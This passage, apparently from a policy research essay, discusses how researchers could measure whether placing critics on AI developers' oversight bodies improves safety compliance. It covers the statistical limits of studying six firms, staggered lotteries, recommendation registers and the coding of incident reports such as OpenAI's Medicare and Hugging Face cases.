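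If developers chose whether to seat critics, measuring the effect would run into the same selection problem that complicates the studies of consumer advocates. A developer that volunteers to seat a critic may already have been more careful than its rivals, or it may have just had a scandal.

Other reforms would also make the effect hard to isolate, as they did after the Alaskan oil spill. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In August, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission used its new enforcement powers under the AI Act for the first time, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord in September. If a developer had also given a critic a seat on its oversight body that August and done more testing by Christmas, any of these events could explain the increase.

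When critics sit on a public body, researchers may have no comparison group. The AI Act's Advisory Forum advises on rules that apply to every developer selling in the EU, so critics began advising on the rules for all of them at the same time. Researchers could compare developers with and without critics only where the critics sit on individual companies' oversight bodies, or where some firms stay outside an industry body that includes critics.

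### The arithmetic of six firms

Even an ideal experiment would be limited by the small number of leading developers. Suppose there are six, and a lottery gives three of them a critic seat. The best possible result would be that, a year later, all three with critics had complied better than all three without.

There are 20 ways to choose three firms from six. If critics' seats had no effect, each choice would be equally likely to match the three best performers, so the probability of a perfect split would be 1/20, or 0.05. No result could favour critics more, so this is also the one-sided p-value. It only just meets the usual standard for statistical significance. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that critics reduce compliance, would double it to 0.10.

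| Firms | Firms with critic seats | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 12 | 6 | 924 | 0.001 |

A perfect split is also unlikely even if the seats work very well. Suppose a developer with a critic has an 80 per cent chance of keeping all its promises in a given year, and a developer without one has a 40 per cent chance. The probability that all three developers with critics keep all their promises and all three without critics break at least one is 0.8³ × 0.6³, or about 11 per cent. Any other result gives a p-value of at least 0.2, so the experiment would miss a doubling of compliance about nine times in ten.

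Counting incidents instead of firms does not solve this. Eighty incidents at OpenAI may share a cause, such as one badly built test environment, and they all happened under the same board. They would help a researcher describe OpenAI more precisely, but they would still cover only one firm.

### Studies that could work

An oversight body could start by keeping a public register of its recommendations. The US health department's inspector general has one, the *Recommendations Tracker*, which in September 2026 listed 1,051 unimplemented recommendations and 3,529 that officials had implemented and closed since the 2017 financial year. An AI oversight body could also record who proposed each recommendation and whether the developer was already planning the change. It should count full and partial adoption separately, whereas Meta's Oversight Board combines them in the figure it reports.

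Close votes would make such a register more informative, as close union ballots did for workplace inspections. On a nine-member board, a proposal that passes by five votes to four has almost the same support as one that fails by four to five. If the developer acts on most proposals that narrowly pass and few that narrowly fail, the board's decisions probably influence what it does. If a proposal passed by one vote with a critic's support, it would have failed had someone opposed to it held her seat. There might be only a few such votes a year, though, and following a recommendation is not the same as obeying a binding rule.

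Researchers could also compare a body's decisions before and after a critic joins, such as how often it excuses a late safety report or how many days of outside testing it requires before a release. They would need to subtract any change over the same period at developers whose oversight stayed the same. If testing rose from 10 days to 24 at a developer with a new critic and from 10 to 18 at the others, the critic's apparent effect would be six days, not 14. Unexpected vacancies might give a fairer comparison than new appointments, because a company does not choose when a member falls ill or takes another job. Resignations in protest, like those at Axon, would have to be excluded.

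Introducing seats in stages would yield more evidence from six firms. A law could require two developers to seat a critic in the first year, two more in the second and the last two in the third, in an order drawn by lot. There are 90 possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value falls from 0.05 to about 0.011. Every developer would end up with a critic, which might make the lottery easier to defend. But a developer that knew its turn was next could improve its compliance before its critic arrived, and developers still waiting might copy better tests from those that went first. Either would make the seats look less effective than they were.

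A body could also use a lottery within a single company. If a developer files 20 safety reports a year, the body could pick ten at random for the critic to read, and researchers could see whether the body demanded more changes to those ten than to the other ten. The developer should not know in advance which reports the critic will read. But it might then write all 20 more carefully, and comparing the two sets would miss that improvement.

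Incident reports are probably the easiest place to start, because some already exist. Two people who don't know which developers have critics on their oversight bodies could code each report independently. The two OpenAI cases show what they might record.

| | Medicare statistics portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 19 June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Who noticed first | OpenAI, in a later review | Hugging Face |
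| How long until OpenAI knew | Up to 54 days | Days |
| Who told whom | OpenAI told Services Australia after 83 days | Hugging Face told OpenAI |

The coders would need original documents where possible, because news reports can get dates wrong. KBIA's story, for example, dates the Medicare breach to 18 July, which would make OpenAI's notice look a month faster than it was.

Researchers could better see what a critic on an oversight body changes if they measured the time a developer takes to notice an incident separately from the time it takes to report it. A critic with no technical staff could press a company to report incidents sooner, but would probably do little to help it notice them faster. To learn whether incidents were becoming rarer, researchers would need someone to search every developer's records equally thoroughly. Regular outside reviews could do this if the reviewers used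 the same method at each company and chose the records themselves.

Warnings that staff gave before an incident may be the most useful evidence. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general asked OpenAI for all material on concerns, complaints or recommendations about additional safeguards for testing. If several developers' records of this kind became public, researchers could check how often someone had foreseen an incident, whether the warning had reached an oversight body, and whether anyone there had the power to act on it.
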